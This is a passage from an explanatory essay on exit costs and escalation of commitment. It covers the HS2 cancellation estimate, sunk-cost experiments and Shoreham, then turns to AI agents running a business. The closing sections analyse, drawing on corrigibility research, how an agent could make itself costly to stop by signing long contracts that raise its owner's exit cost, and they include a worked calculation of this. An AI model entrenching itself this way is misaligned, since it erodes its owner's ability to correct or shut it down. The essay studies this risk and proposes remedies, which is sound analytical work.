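The cancellation estimate comes from HS2 Ltd's chief executive, Wild (2026), in *HS2 cancellation cost advice*. By then, the company had begun 45 viaducts and 132 bridges and bored four tunnels. Wild wrote that current law would require it to demolish everything and restore the land, and that removing some structures would cost more than building them had. He therefore assumed that Parliament would relax the law and that HS2 Ltd would only make the sites safe and acceptable, for instance by capping tunnels and completing some structures to keep them stable.

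Wild put the cost of this work at 35% to 55% of what HS2 Ltd had already spent on civil engineering and stations. At the midpoint, each £1 spent on construction adds 45p to the cost of cancelling and, if the work goes to plan, takes £1 off the cost of finishing, so both effects favour finishing.

He then added indirect costs and contractors' claims, subtracted expected profits from land sales, and applied a 66% margin for optimism, giving the range of £33 billion to £58 billion. Without that margin, the range would be about £20 billion to £35 billion, and the choice would be much closer. Wild warned that he had no comparable cancellation to check the figures against, but he thought the true cost could well be higher. The Department for Transport reviewed the estimate and found it reasonable, but the company that would lose its project had supplied this figure, which did more than any other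 to save the project.

The way officials present the result can also mislead. Suppose that finishing a railway costs £50 billion and brings £30 billion of benefits, a loss of £20 billion from today onward. If cancelling costs £35 billion, finishing costs only £15 billion more than cancelling, so the official ratio is 30 divided by 15, or 2. If cancelling costs £45 billion, the ratio rises to 6, although the railway is no better. The department's label for its 2026 range, "medium to very high value for money", therefore means only that finishing is better than cancelling. Officials told the National Audit Office that the government had relied on advice that the ratio exceeded 1.5, rather than on the full range.

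The transport secretary gave the same reason in public. Infrastructure Intelligence's *HS2 to cost up to £102.7bn* reports her argument that cancelling could cost as much as finishing and would bring no lasting benefit. She was probably right on the official figures, but the Department for Transport's *HS2 6-monthly report to Parliament* (2026) admits that past estimates were "clearly inaccurate", and the new ones are still highly uncertain. HS2 Ltd expects a firm budget and schedule by spring 2027, and full services from London to start between 2040 and 2043. The Public Accounts Committee's *Delivering HS2 and Euston* (2026) says MPs called Wild and senior officials to a September 14 hearing on the new costs.

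Phase Two was far easier to stop. The government had spent £2.6 billion on it by the end of March 2026, but HS2 Ltd had built very little. The company expects to restore the land for less than £40 million. Much of the remaining work is filling in about 500 boreholes.

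## Escalation of commitment in the people who decide

Escalation of commitment, in which people keep funding a failing venture because of what they have already spent on it, works like an extra exit cost that exists only in the owner's mind.

In the earlier example, a venture's future value G was equally likely to be anywhere from −$400,000 to +$600,000. Suppose giving up feels as bad to the owner as losing $100,000, although no money changes hands. The owner now stops only if G is below −X − $100,000, rather than below −X.

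| Exit cost X | Chance of stopping without the reluctance | Chance with it | Value of the review without it | Value with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | 30% | $80,000 | $75,000 |
| $100,000 | 30% | 20% | $45,000 | $40,000 |
| $200,000 | 20% | 10% | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| $300,000 | 10% | 0% | $5,000 | $0 |

The reluctance costs the owner an average of $5,000 in every row. This imaginary exit cost does less harm than a real one of $100,000, which would cost an owner with no other commitments $35,000. But if contracts have already raised X to $300,000, the review is worth only $5,000 even without the reluctance, and the reluctance removes the last chance that the owner will stop.

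### Staw's experiment

Research on escalation began with an experiment by Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. He asked 240 business students to play a financial executive at a company with falling profits. The company had $10 million to invest in either its consumer products division or its industrial products division. Some students chose the division, while others read that another executive had already chosen it. All then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had done either better or worse than the other. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions however they liked.

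Students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it fail gave the failing division about $13 million of the $20 million. The other three groups averaged from a little over $8 million to about $9.5 million. After a success, it made no real difference who had chosen, according to Bazerman and colleagues' (1984) account of the experiment. Staw concluded that people invest more in their own failures to justify the original decision, since a late success would prove them right.

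The difference may simply reflect which division the students preferred. Those who chose a division presumably picked the one they liked better, while about half of the others read that an executive had picked the one they liked less. Suppose every student gives $12 million to their favorite division and $8 million to the other, regardless of who made the first choice. The students who chose would then give the chosen division $12 million, and the others would give it $10 million on average, even if no one was trying to justify an earlier decision.

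*Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) tested this explanation in two experiments and found that responsibility had no effect beyond that of preference. People who had not made the first decision but agreed with it reinvested about as much as people who had made it. Merely liking one division cannot explain all of Staw's results, because it should have raised investment after a success too. Perhaps people who favor a project also find it easier to explain away its bad results.

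### Money already spent

Everyone in Staw's experiment knew about the same $10 million, so he tested the effect of responsibility, not sunk cost. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, varied the spending. They arranged for a university theater to sell season tickets to 60 people who had come to buy one, charging some the full $15 and giving others, chosen at random, $2 or $7 off. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used about 4.1 of their tickets on average, and those with discounts used about 3.3. The difference faded in the second half.

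In another of their experiments, people imagined running an airline that was spending $10 million to develop a plane that radar could not detect. When the project was 90% complete, a rival started selling a plane that also avoided radar and was faster and cheaper to run. Of the 48 people who read this version, 41 would have spent the last $1 million. Only 10 of another 60 people would have spent $1 million on such a plane when the company had not yet started one.

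Arkes and Blumer also quote a nuclear-industry executive who hoped to get more power plants under construction before opponents noticed, reasoning that nobody sensible would abandon a $2.5 billion project. His plan did not depend on anyone making a mistake, because a half-built power plant may well be worth finishing, as the half-fitted café was.

The two versions of the plane story differ in both the money spent and the work completed, since the plane is almost finished in one of them. Conlon and Garland (1993) varied the amount spent and the percentage completed independently. People were more willing to pay for projects that were closer to completion, and the amount spent made little difference on its own. This is partly sensible because, as Northcraft and Neale (1986) point out, small finishing costs often bring large returns near the end of a project. But finishing a plane that nobody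 will buy brings no return, however little work remains.

The percentage completed in an agent's progress reports could therefore influence an owner more than the money spent, and it can also mislead. In the earlier software example, the estimated cost to finish rose from $420,000 at the first renewal to $480,000 at the fourth. If the agent calculated progress by dividing the money spent by the latest estimate of the total cost, it would report 32% at the first renewal, then 48%, 57% and 63%. Every report would be arithmetically correct, and the project would seem to be nearing completion even though the cost to finish, which is the figure the owner needs, had grown.

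A dislike of waste may also be behind some of these decisions. *The Psychology of Waste* (Arkes, 1996) argued that people sometimes act against their own interest to avoid wasting something or appearing wasteful. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* later tried to repeat all three of its studies and succeeded with two. An owner bothered by waste may find it easier to close a café when another business will use the ovens, even if that business pays very little for them.

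### When the agent spent the money

An owner who comes back after six months to find a half-fitted café did not choose to build it. The students in Staw's study who read about another executive's choice likewise had not made that choice themselves, and they gave slightly less than half of the new money to the failing division. On Staw's evidence, delegation should make it easier for the owner to stop the project.

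The resemblance is incomplete because the owner chose the agent and wrote its mandate, and closing the café may feel like admitting that this was a mistake. The owner has also lost real money, unlike Staw's students. By the time of the review, the owner may have read months of enthusiastic reports about the café. If Schulz-Hardt and colleagues are right that preference matters more than responsibility, an owner who has come to like the project could be as reluctant to stop as one who started it.

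People also persist with something because someone else has invested in it. In *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect*, Olivola (2018) found this effect repeatedly across eight experiments with 6,076 participants in total. In one scenario, people were more willing to keep eating a cake they weren't enjoying when another person had put more into providing it. The effect did not depend on how close the participant was to that person, or on whether that person would ever find out.

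Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009), in *Vicarious Entrapment*, found instead that closeness can lead people to put more into someone else's failing choice. In their first experiment, 55 students took over Staw's fictional company after another student's choice had failed. Half of them first imagined how that student had felt while making the decision, and they gave more money to the failing division than those who had tried to be objective. In the second, 54 students reviewed a poorly performing employee whom someone else had hired. Those who had earlier imagined a day in the life of that manager gave the employee larger raises and more vacation days. The third experiment used 33 economics students, who presumably knew that sunk costs should not matter. Those who had written about a time they worked with others invested more in a stranger's failed choice than those who had written about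 working alone.

These groups were small, and two of the three results barely reached statistical significance. Olivola's much larger sample is better evidence, and it suggests that an owner may honor other people's sunk costs without feeling any connection to those people.

Neither set of experiments involved an AI agent. People might feel no obligation towards a program that spent six months designing a café, since it gave up nothing to do so. They might feel more obligation towards the barista who came in on weekends to paint the walls. But an owner could still feel connected to an agent that has a name and writes about the shop in the first person, as Luna does. Researchers could easily test the effect on decisions to close by telling some people that a person had run the failing café and others that an AI agent had.

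### How well the findings have held up

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated Staw's experiment with 365 Polish speakers, about 50% more participants than in the original. Participants gave more money to successful products, and it made no difference who had made the first investment. With a sample that size, the researchers would probably have detected even a fairly small effect.

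Staw had also asked the students who chose a division to write a short justification, but Białek and colleagues dropped this step because it could itself have affected the results. Writing the justification may have produced some of the commitment that Staw observed. If so, an owner who has to defend a project to a partner or a lender may become more attached to it.

Other attempts have produced mixed results. Singer and Singer (1986) gave people responsibility for a failed choice and found that they either cut its funding or split the money about equally. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists two replications of Staw, a failed one by Białek and colleagues and a mixed one. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw. Experimenters have also found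 the effect outside imaginary companies, in a poker-like game where people reinvested more after their own decisions with real money at stake.

Evidence for the sunk cost effect is also mixed. Białek and colleagues cite one recent successful replication and several failures. In one experiment they describe, the same people honored sunk costs when answering hypothetical questions and did the opposite when making actual choices. Effort may also differ from money, as Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) report failed direct replications of an earlier finding about sunk mental effort.

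Sleesman and colleagues (2012) statistically combined decades of escalation research in a meta-analysis. The causes they covered range from protecting one's image to conflicts of interest between managers and owners, and some are not errors of judgment. A meta-analysis of published work can exaggerate an effect if researchers tend not to publish experiments that show no effect.

Some owners will probably escalate their commitment in some situations, but it seems unsafe to assume that every owner will, or to use the same dollar figure for all who do. The $100,000 in the table above could be far too high for an experienced investor and too low for someone who has put a family's savings into a shop.

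### Shoreham

An organization can be slower to stop than any of the people in it. In *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, Ross and Staw (1993) studied the Long Island Lighting Company, an electricity supplier near New York City. In the mid-1960s the company announced a nuclear power plant at Shoreham, estimated to cost $75 million. By the late 1970s the estimate was close to $2 billion. The company agreed to abandon the plant in 1989. By then it had spent more than $5 billion, and the plant had never operated commercially. Gunia and colleagues put the total at over $6 billion.

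Staw and Ross had earlier divided the causes of escalation into four groups, which they expected to become important at different stages. Shoreham has examples of all four.

Project causes, which come from the economics of the venture, mattered most at the start. Forecasts of cheap nuclear power and rising demand for electricity made the plant look like a good investment. It would earn nothing for years even if all went well, so a lack of income was not a sign of trouble.

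As costs rose, psychological causes became more important. Managers who had argued for the plant had a reason to treat each setback as temporary. Social causes strengthened at about the same time, because the company was defending the plant in public and cancelling it would have meant conceding to its opponents. Thousands of people demonstrated against the plant in 1979, soon after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In 1983 the county declared that it could not safely evacuate residents in an emergency.

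Structural causes, which are built into how an organization works and funds itself, dominated the later years. The company had put so much money into Shoreham that its survival depended on recovering the cost from its customers. If it abandoned the plant on its own, regulators might not let it charge customers for that cost, and by 1984 the company was already close to bankruptcy.

The company finally stopped when New York State helped to pay for the exit. Under the 1989 agreement, the company would hand the plant to a public authority for $1, and customers would cover most of the cost through higher electricity bills. The agreement greatly reduced the company's exit cost without changing the amount already spent, and this reduction seems to have mattered more than any change in its managers' thinking.

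Ross and Staw could not measure how much each cause contributed, because they studied only one company and had no similar company without the psychological pressures to compare it with. The order in which the causes appeared is still useful for thinking about an agent's mandate. At Shoreham, the four causes built up over two decades. An agent can start a project, announce it and sign contracts for it within six months, so its owner may face the later causes at the first review.

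### Persisting for good reasons

Some economists doubt that people who seem to be escalating are making a mistake. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that past spending often contains information about the future. Their argument depends on the chance that the next payment will finish a project, given that earlier ones have not.

Suppose an agent is writing software whose total cost is equally likely to be anything up to $500,000. The first $50,000 has a 10% chance of finishing it, but if the agent has spent $400,000 without finishing it, the next $50,000 has a 50% chance. So in this case it is sensible to become more willing to pay as the spending grows.

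The same reasoning can favor stopping. Suppose half of projects cost between nothing and $100,000, with every amount equally likely, and the other half are impossible. The first $50,000 then has a 25% chance of finishing the project. After $100,000 without success, the project must be impossible, so another $50,000 has no chance of finishing it. Past spending is irrelevant only if the chance of finishing with the next payment never changes, which McAfee and colleagues call a special case. An owner therefore needs to consider what past spending reveals about this kind of project, because ignoring it could lead to the wrong decision.

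They also argue that a large loss can make a project more worth continuing, because it shows that returns vary widely. There may be large gains as well, and the owner can still stop later. This argument fails if the agent keeps signing contracts that make stopping later more expensive.

*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, a review by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, goes further, arguing that there is little evidence that honoring sunk costs harms individuals and that it may sometimes help them learn. A person who always switches to the most promising new project may never finish one, and so never find out what any of them was worth. Branwen accepts that organizations probably do have a problem, but attributes it mostly to causes other than psychology, such as officials keeping a project alive because it benefits them and someone else is paying.

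His example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner that gave the sunk-cost fallacy one of its other names, the Concorde fallacy. The British government privately regarded it as a commercial disaster and came close to cancelling it, but political and legal obstacles kept Britain and France in the project, including a treaty that neither could easily leave. Concorde is therefore partly an example of a high exit cost, which even a rational government would have had to consider.

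Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues had earlier made a similar point in *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*, using a computer simulation in which a project's funders keep paying past the point where benefits equal costs, although none of them makes an error. *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior* (Bowen and Radzicki, 1991) suggested that the costs a decision-maker would incur only by stopping may be crucial to the decision to continue. X measures these costs, and a researcher who leaves them out will mistake a rational decision to continue for irrational escalation.

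Persistence can also earn trust. *Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three experiments with 3,888 participants in total. People entrusted 29% more money to decision-makers who had escalated their commitment, and these decision-makers later proved more trustworthy, returning 15% more money than those who had pulled back. An owner with a reputation for seeing things through may get better terms from suppliers. That benefit belongs in G, and it could justify keeping a slightly unprofitable shop open, but hardly a ruinous one.

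Most of these objections don't apply to the theater experiment. Everyone had already decided to buy a season ticket, and everyone could see the same plays at no further cost. Chance determined the price, so it didn't indicate how good the plays would be, and no contract required anyone to attend. Yet people who had paid more attended more often, at least for a few months. Olivola's experiments also partly avoid the objections, because another person's spending often doesn't indicate how much the participant will enjoy the result.

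Staw's experiment is harder to defend as evidence of escalation. A student who chose the consumer division may have had reasons that five bad years did not fully refute, and would then be right to give it more money than someone without those reasons. Shoreham and Concorde are weaker evidence still, because stopping either project carried large costs of its own. Psychology may have played a part in both, but the fact that work continued does not show how large that part was.

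### A new person to decide

If people escalate to defend their own decisions, somebody else should decide whether to continue. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the Credit Window*, looked for this kind of escalation in nine years of records from 132 California banks. After senior managers left, banks tended to set aside more money for bad loans and write more of them off. There was no such pattern after changes in outside directors, who had not made the loans.

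This is some of the best evidence from real organizations, but it has another possible explanation. A new manager can blame bad loans on the old one, and writing them off early makes later results look better. New managers may therefore write off too much, while old ones write off too little. An owner who asks a new person to review an agent's work should watch for the same incentive, especially if that person wants to run the shop.

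*An empirical test of Staw and Ross's prescriptions* (Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, 1989) found only conditional support for the remedy in a working organization. Gunia and colleagues recommend a true outsider, because a new decision-maker who feels connected to the old one may take over the commitment.

People can also evade such a system. McNamara and colleagues (2002) studied a bank that tried to limit escalation by watching risky loans more closely and sometimes giving them to another officer. Loan officers became reluctant to report that a borrower was getting into trouble, because doing so could trigger the extra scrutiny. In a review, Branwen judges that the system still seems to have been an improvement overall. If an owner brings in an outside reviewer only when an agent reports bad news, that rule could likewise discourage reporting. A review on a fixed date does not depend on what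 the agent reports.

An outside reviewer will know less about the business. An accountant who has never seen the shop has no attachment to the café, but may not know that the agent promised an artist space on its walls. The owner can reduce this problem by giving the reviewer a list of the shop's commitments and the cost of ending each one, without the story of how the café came about.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

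An owner can also set the conditions for stopping before becoming attached to a project. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, gave managers a simulated new product that was losing money, and many chose to keep it. Managers were more willing to drop it when they had committed to a stopping rule in advance or were new to the decision.

A lighter version of this method may also help. In *Planning to deliberate thoroughly* (Doerflinger et al., 2017), people who planned to think carefully when they reached a critical point were less likely to stick with a failing course of action. This held in all three experiments, one with a standard escalation scenario and two based on poker. An owner could make such a plan in a minute: "When the January figures arrive, I will work out the cost to finish before I read anything else."

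A rule set in advance can become wrong if the agent signs new contracts. Suppose an owner on a monthly tenancy decides to close the shop if it loses more than $5,000 a month. The agent then signs a lease at $7,500 a month that the owner can neither sublet nor settle. With twelve months left on the lease, the shop is losing $5,500 a month. Under the rule, the owner should close, but that would cost $90,000 in rent, compared with a loss of $66,000 from staying open. The owner would be right to break the rule, and will find it easier to break the next one. The rule would have worked if it had also limited what the agent could sign.

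Holding people accountable for how they decide, instead of for how things turn out, once looked like another promising remedy. Simonson and Staw tested it, among other methods, in a 1992 study. But FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* reports that a 2021 replication did not find the original effects, even in a second experiment that made people more strongly accountable.

The wording of the decision may matter too. After bad news, people often feel they should do something. In four experiments, people escalated more when continuing was described as action and stopping as inaction than when the descriptions were reversed. As a side effect, mandates that expire automatically could increase escalation, because an owner has to sign something to continue but can stop by doing nothing. Asking the owner to sign either a renewal or an instruction to wind the venture down would make both choices an action.

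### Advice from a language model

A language model is a cheap source of outside advice. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British company that studies decision-making, tested whether such advice helps in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). It recruited 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. They imagined having booked a hotel room for a club's annual meeting, after which the local library offered a better room for free. Half of them had already paid a non-refundable $300 for the hotel. The other half had paid a $30 deposit and would owe $270 on the day. (British participants saw the same amounts in pounds.)

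Without AI help, people who had paid the full $300 were 29 percentage points more likely to choose the hotel. The gap was 16 points among people who had to consult an assistant based on Google's Gemini model before answering. The assistant recommended the library regardless of how much the person had already spent. Offering the assistant without requiring its use did not significantly reduce the gap, and neither did a version that asked people to reflect without giving them an answer.

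The 29-point gap probably overstates how much people honored sunk costs. Someone who had paid $300 could use the hotel at no further cost, while someone who had paid the deposit still owed $270. A person who preferred the hotel could therefore sensibly choose it in the first case and not in the second. Also, 30% of the people who had to use the assistant dropped out before the end, compared with 6% of those without it, and the ones who stayed may have been more patient or more open to advice.

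The benefit did not last. When BIT took the assistant away and asked about a non-refundable ticket to a badly reviewed film, people who had used it did no better than the others. An owner would therefore need the advice again at every renewal. The quality of the advice also matters, because in BIT's magazine subscription scenario, the same assistant made people more susceptible to a misleading price comparison.

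The library was also an easy case, since it was plainly better and BIT had described both rooms accurately. At a renewal, the model has only the figures it is given, so if the owner passes on the agent's own estimates, the model's advice will repeat the agent's errors. The owner should also ask a different model from the one that has been running the shop, since the decision is whether to renew that one's mandate.

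## Why an agent accumulates commitments, with or without intent

An owner who comes back to a three-year lease, a half-fitted café and a list of promises will want to know why the agent made these commitments. It may have done its job well by the measure the owner gave it, stuck with a failing plan as people often do, or acted to make itself hard to stop. The contracts could look the same in each case, so the owner may not be able to tell from them which explanation is right.

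### Long contracts are cheaper if nobody plans to stop

Suppose an agent can rent a shop for three years at $7,500 a month, or by the month at $9,000. Over three years the lease costs $270,000 and the monthly tenancy $324,000. An agent told to run a profitable shop will take the lease and save its owner $54,000.

The lease is a good choice only if the shop is likely to stay open. If the shop attracts no customers, the owner will close it after six months and can neither sublet nor settle. The lease then costs $270,000, while the monthly tenancy costs $54,000. If the chance of this failure is 20%, the two options have the same expected cost. If it is 40%, the monthly tenancy is cheaper by $54,000 on average.

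An agent can get this wrong without being careless or disloyal. If its goal is to make the shop profitable, it may plan only for a shop that stays open. Or the owner may judge it on the profit it has made by the six-month renewal. By then the lease would have cost $45,000 and the monthly tenancy $54,000. The lease therefore looks $9,000 better even if the shop closes the next day, because the other $225,000 of rent is not yet due.

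Early commitments also save time. An agent that orders shelves in December can open a shop on March 1, but one that waits for the owner's decision in January may open several weeks later. The accounts will show the lost sales but not the value of being able to change course. Human managers whose bonuses depend on this year's results have the same incentive to commit early. That incentive is enough to explain why Mona signed a three-year electricity contract for a café that had only enough money for a few months.

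TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* draws the related lesson that combining a narrow target with a lot of freedom can be costly, based on a simulation in which that model ran a business. The article is mostly about how agents treat customers and suppliers, but it includes contract language among the things a person should review when the stakes are high.

Commitments also lower the expected cost of making further commitments. In the earlier example of a venture with an uncertain future, an owner with no exit costs stops 40% of the time, so each extra dollar of exit cost costs that owner about 40 cents on average. Once the exit cost X has reached $300,000, the owner stops only 10% of the time, and another dollar costs about 10 cents. An agent that weighed lost choice perfectly would therefore turn down some long contracts at the start and accept identical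 ones a few months later. If the early commitments were worth making, the agent could leave its owner with almost no choice at the renewal even though each of its decisions was correct.

### Whether language models escalate

Language models learn from human writing, so they might have learned people's habit of investing more in their own failing projects. An agent with this habit would sign another contract for a café it should abandon.

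*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) reports 6,500 trials in which o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, was given versions of Staw's investment task. In the version closest to the original, when the division it had first chosen failed, the model gave that division an average of $4.65 million of the next $20 million, compared with about $13 million from Staw's students.

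When a predecessor had made the failed choice, o4-mini gave the division slightly more, $5.18 million. After a success, it gave the chosen division over $14 million, whoever had chosen it. So the model moved money away from failures, and a little more when the failure was its own. It did this even though the prompt said its job depended on sound judgment.

The model behaved very differently in two other experiments. In one, two instances of it exchanged three rounds of messages about how to invest after a failure. They escalated in 99.2% of trials when the prompt described them as peers, and in 46.2% when one was the executive and the other only advised. In the other, a single instance played a vice president who had championed a failing division for more than two decades. It gave that division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget.

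The result for peers would worry an owner who has two agents run a shop as equals in the hope that each will catch the other's mistakes. But some of the reported figures contradict each other. For the two groups, the results table gives 46.2% and 99.2% both as the share of trials that escalated and as the average share of money that went to the consumer products division. The groups were almost equal in size, so the overall average share should be about 73%, but the table puts it at 48.7%. The experiment also lacked a condition in which a single model made the same decision, so it can't show how much the discussion affected the decision.

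The prompt gave the vice president strong personal reasons to protect the failing division: stock options tied to it, fear of losing the job, a divorce and a child's college tuition. It also asked the model to consider its legacy. For someone in that position, giving the division more money might be selfish without necessarily being an error, and a model that plays the part well would do the same. Barkett and colleagues had no comparison group that was given the same business figures without the personal details.

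In a fourth experiment, which produced an odd result, the model advised an executive who had already invested in one of two divisions and now proposed either to reinvest in it or to switch to the other.

| Result of the first investment | Executive's new plan | Trials in which the model supported the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Reinvest in the same division | 5.6% |
| Good | Switch to the other division | 85.8% |
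| Poor | Reinvest in the same division | 0% |
| Poor | Switch to the other division | 12.6% |

Taken at face value, the figures show that the model usually advised leaving a successful division and hardly ever advised leaving a failing one. This is hard to reconcile with its sensible choices as an investor, and Barkett and colleagues do not explain it. If the researchers had accidentally recorded opposition as support, three of the four figures would make sense. But the model would then have supported reinvesting in the failing division every time, the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

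The large number of trials also provides little evidence about other models, because hundreds of answers from one model to nearly the same prompt mainly show how consistently that model responds. The most believable result is the first, that o4-mini on its own did not escalate in a plain version of the task.

### Tests from 2026

A model may also recognize a famous experiment and give the answer it associates with that experiment. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested for this by naming the experiment in only some prompts and by replacing the textbook story with an invented one in half of the trials. One experiment measures whether people go along with a group that is obviously wrong. In the textbook version, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group when the prompt left out the experiment's name, but did so 83% of the time when the prompt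 included it.

Bose found practically no sunk cost effect in the same model, with or without the name and in both versions of the story. In people, past spending raises the share who continue by about 35 percentage points. Bose tested sunk cost on only this model, but cites a study of eight models in which the effect was weak or negligible.

Other results are less uniform. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three older models for a group of biases that includes sunk cost and a preference for the status quo. Cues meant to trigger these biases shifted answers by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points, and prompts meant to counteract the biases made them slightly worse. These averages don't show how much of the shift came from sunk cost. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a game in which people tend to stick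 with a goal long after it stops being the best one. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much as people do, while other models ranged from one extreme of persistence to the other.

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) reports the test closest to an agent's daily work. The models had to search small collections of invented documents to answer questions, such as which organization the curator of a fictional event had founded. Some runs began with a record of ten earlier searches along a trail that led nowhere. Others began with a record of the same length about irrelevant documents, or with no record. Xiao and Yu measured how often each model moved to the trail that led to the answer.

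Eight of the nine models changed direction less often after the dead-end record than after the irrelevant one. The drop was 15 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and 5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was by far the largest for Qwen3-Next, which changed direction in 87% of runs after the irrelevant record and 23.5% after the dead-end one.

Describing the earlier work as the model's own rather than another assistant's made no detectable difference, so the models were probably not defending their own decisions. They may have treated the trail as a clue about where to look, since the record did not say it was a dead end. If long-running agents behave the same way, replacing one may not change the plan, because a successor that reads its predecessor's notes could continue it.

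The effect may be weaker when a model has done the work itself. In a smaller, exploratory test, Xiao and Yu rigged the early search results so that the models reached the dead end through their own searches. Many runs ended before the model got to an unrigged search, but the models that got to one generally changed direction.

These experiments give little sign that current models put more money into failures to justify themselves. There is better evidence that they tend to continue whatever pattern they see in the record. That tendency alone could cause commitments to build up in a shop, where an agent might reorder from a supplier mainly because its notes mention that supplier so often. But none of the tests gave a model real contracts or told it what stopping would cost.

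### Managers who make themselves costly to replace

Economists have studied how human managers deliberately make themselves harder to replace. Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, describe a railroad with more cash than it needs. Its chief executive can pay the cash to shareholders or spend it on the railroad. If nobody else could run the railroad as well, spending the money makes the executive harder to replace, so the executive may spend it even when shareholders would gain more from a dividend. A secretary who designs a filing system that nobody else can follow also becomes harder to replace.

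In their model, an investment I earns a profit, before subtracting its cost, of a × B(I) under the present manager and b × B(I) under the best available replacement. Here a and b are the two managers' abilities, and a is larger. B(I) rises with I, but each extra dollar invested adds less. Shareholders want the manager to stop investing when another dollar would bring in less than a dollar of profit. But the manager negotiates pay after making the investment, when its cost is sunk. The pay depends on how much more the company earns under this manager than under the replacement, which is (a − b) × B(I). That difference grows with I, so the manager keeps investing past the point where shareholders want to stop.

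For example, let B(I) = 2√I, a = 10 and b = 8, with all amounts in thousands of dollars. The best investment for shareholders is $100,000, which leaves $100,000 after its cost. Suppose the manager owns 10% of the shares and receives half of the gap as pay. A manager maximizing the total of pay and share value will invest $361,000. This raises the manager's pay from $20,000 to $38,000, but it cuts what the company has left after the investment, before paying the manager, from $100,000 to $19,000. Shleifer and Vishny point out that managers can cause very large losses for fairly small personal gains.

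Several things limit the damage. A manager who owned half the shares in this example would invest only $121,000, and the company would lose just $1,000 of value. If a replacement were equally good, the manager would invest the $100,000 shareholders want. Companies can also cap what a manager may spend, dismiss one who loses too much, or promise generous severance pay so that leaving hurts less.

The investment also has to be hard to undo. Shleifer and Vishny argue that hiring workers does little to protect a manager, because a successor can dismiss them. Unwritten promises protect the manager better. Valuable employees may stay because they trust the manager to promote them, and some may leave if the manager leaves. A manager can also take out a loan on good terms that falls due if the management changes, but a board can read that clause and object to it. Unwritten promises are much harder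 for a board to monitor.

Shleifer and Vishny cite evidence that fits their model, such as companies that lost market value when they announced acquisitions. But they admit that it would be extremely difficult to rule out a simpler explanation, that managers invest in whatever they enjoy running.

### An agent without a salary

Much of this model applies to an AI agent regardless of its motives. If an agent writes a shop's ordering software to suit its own way of working, it creates the same gap between itself and a successor, and the cost is already sunk when its mandate comes up for renewal.

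The motive for overinvesting applies less readily to an AI agent. In the model, managers overinvest because it raises their pay. Without that gain, a manager who owns even a few shares would invest exactly what shareholders want. An agent with no salary, career, or other reason to prefer staying in charge has no motive to make itself harder to replace. Severance pay would not affect its choices either.

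But the preference for staying can be unselfish. Shleifer and Vishny leave open what managers ultimately want and look at how they put themselves in a position to get it. An agent might want only for the shop to succeed. If it expects to run the shop better than any successor, it has a reason to stay in charge, and it could make itself costly to replace while sincerely believing that this helps the owner.

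An agent's successor may often differ little from it, because the successor can be the same model with the same files. Catalini and colleagues argue that agents can also do much of the work of switching. An agent would then have little to gain from making itself hard to replace. An agent that wanted to keep going could still make the venture expensive to close, for example by signing a long lease, though the lease would not stop the owner from installing a different agent.

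### Influencing the decision without touching the switch

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* that almost any goal can give an agent a default incentive to avoid shutdown, because the agent usually achieves more of its goal if it keeps running. They call an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or turn it off. They study a simple case in which the agent acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again.

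Before the programmers decide whether to press the button, the agent may be able to make them less likely to press it, at some loss to itself. Soares and colleagues mention deceiving the programmers or physically blocking them. They do not discuss exit costs, but raising the owner's exit cost fits the same mathematical description. In the earlier example, raising X from zero to $300,000 increased the chance of renewal from 60% to 90%.

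Suppose that finishing its task is worth 100 points to an agent and being stopped is worth nothing. Without commitments, the agent has a 60% chance of renewal, so it can expect 60 points. Signing contracts on poor terms reduces the value of finishing to 90 points but raises the chance of renewal to 90%, so it can then expect 81. It will therefore sign them. It would refuse only if being stopped were worth more than 70 points.

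After this, the owner can still switch the agent off. The agent may have told the owner the whole truth, and the owner correctly decides from accurate information to keep it running. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar position for organizations that depend on AI. They may keep the legal authority and physical access to turn a system off, but find it increasingly difficult because they have no workable alternative.

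An agent can also make a shutdown less likely by doing excellent work, which no owner would object to. Soares and colleagues also note that some actions that fit their description are harmless. In the stopping rule, good work raises G, the value of continuing, while an expensive lease with no way out mostly raises X. A cheap long lease raises both, so an owner can't tell from the lease alone what the agent was trying to do.

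One way to remove the incentive is to compensate the agent for being stopped. Soares and colleagues examine a method called utility indifference. If the programmers press the shutdown button, the method adjusts the agent's score so that its expected score equals what it would have expected if they hadn't. The agent will not give up any expected score to avoid being stopped, so it will no longer sign contracts on poor terms for that purpose.

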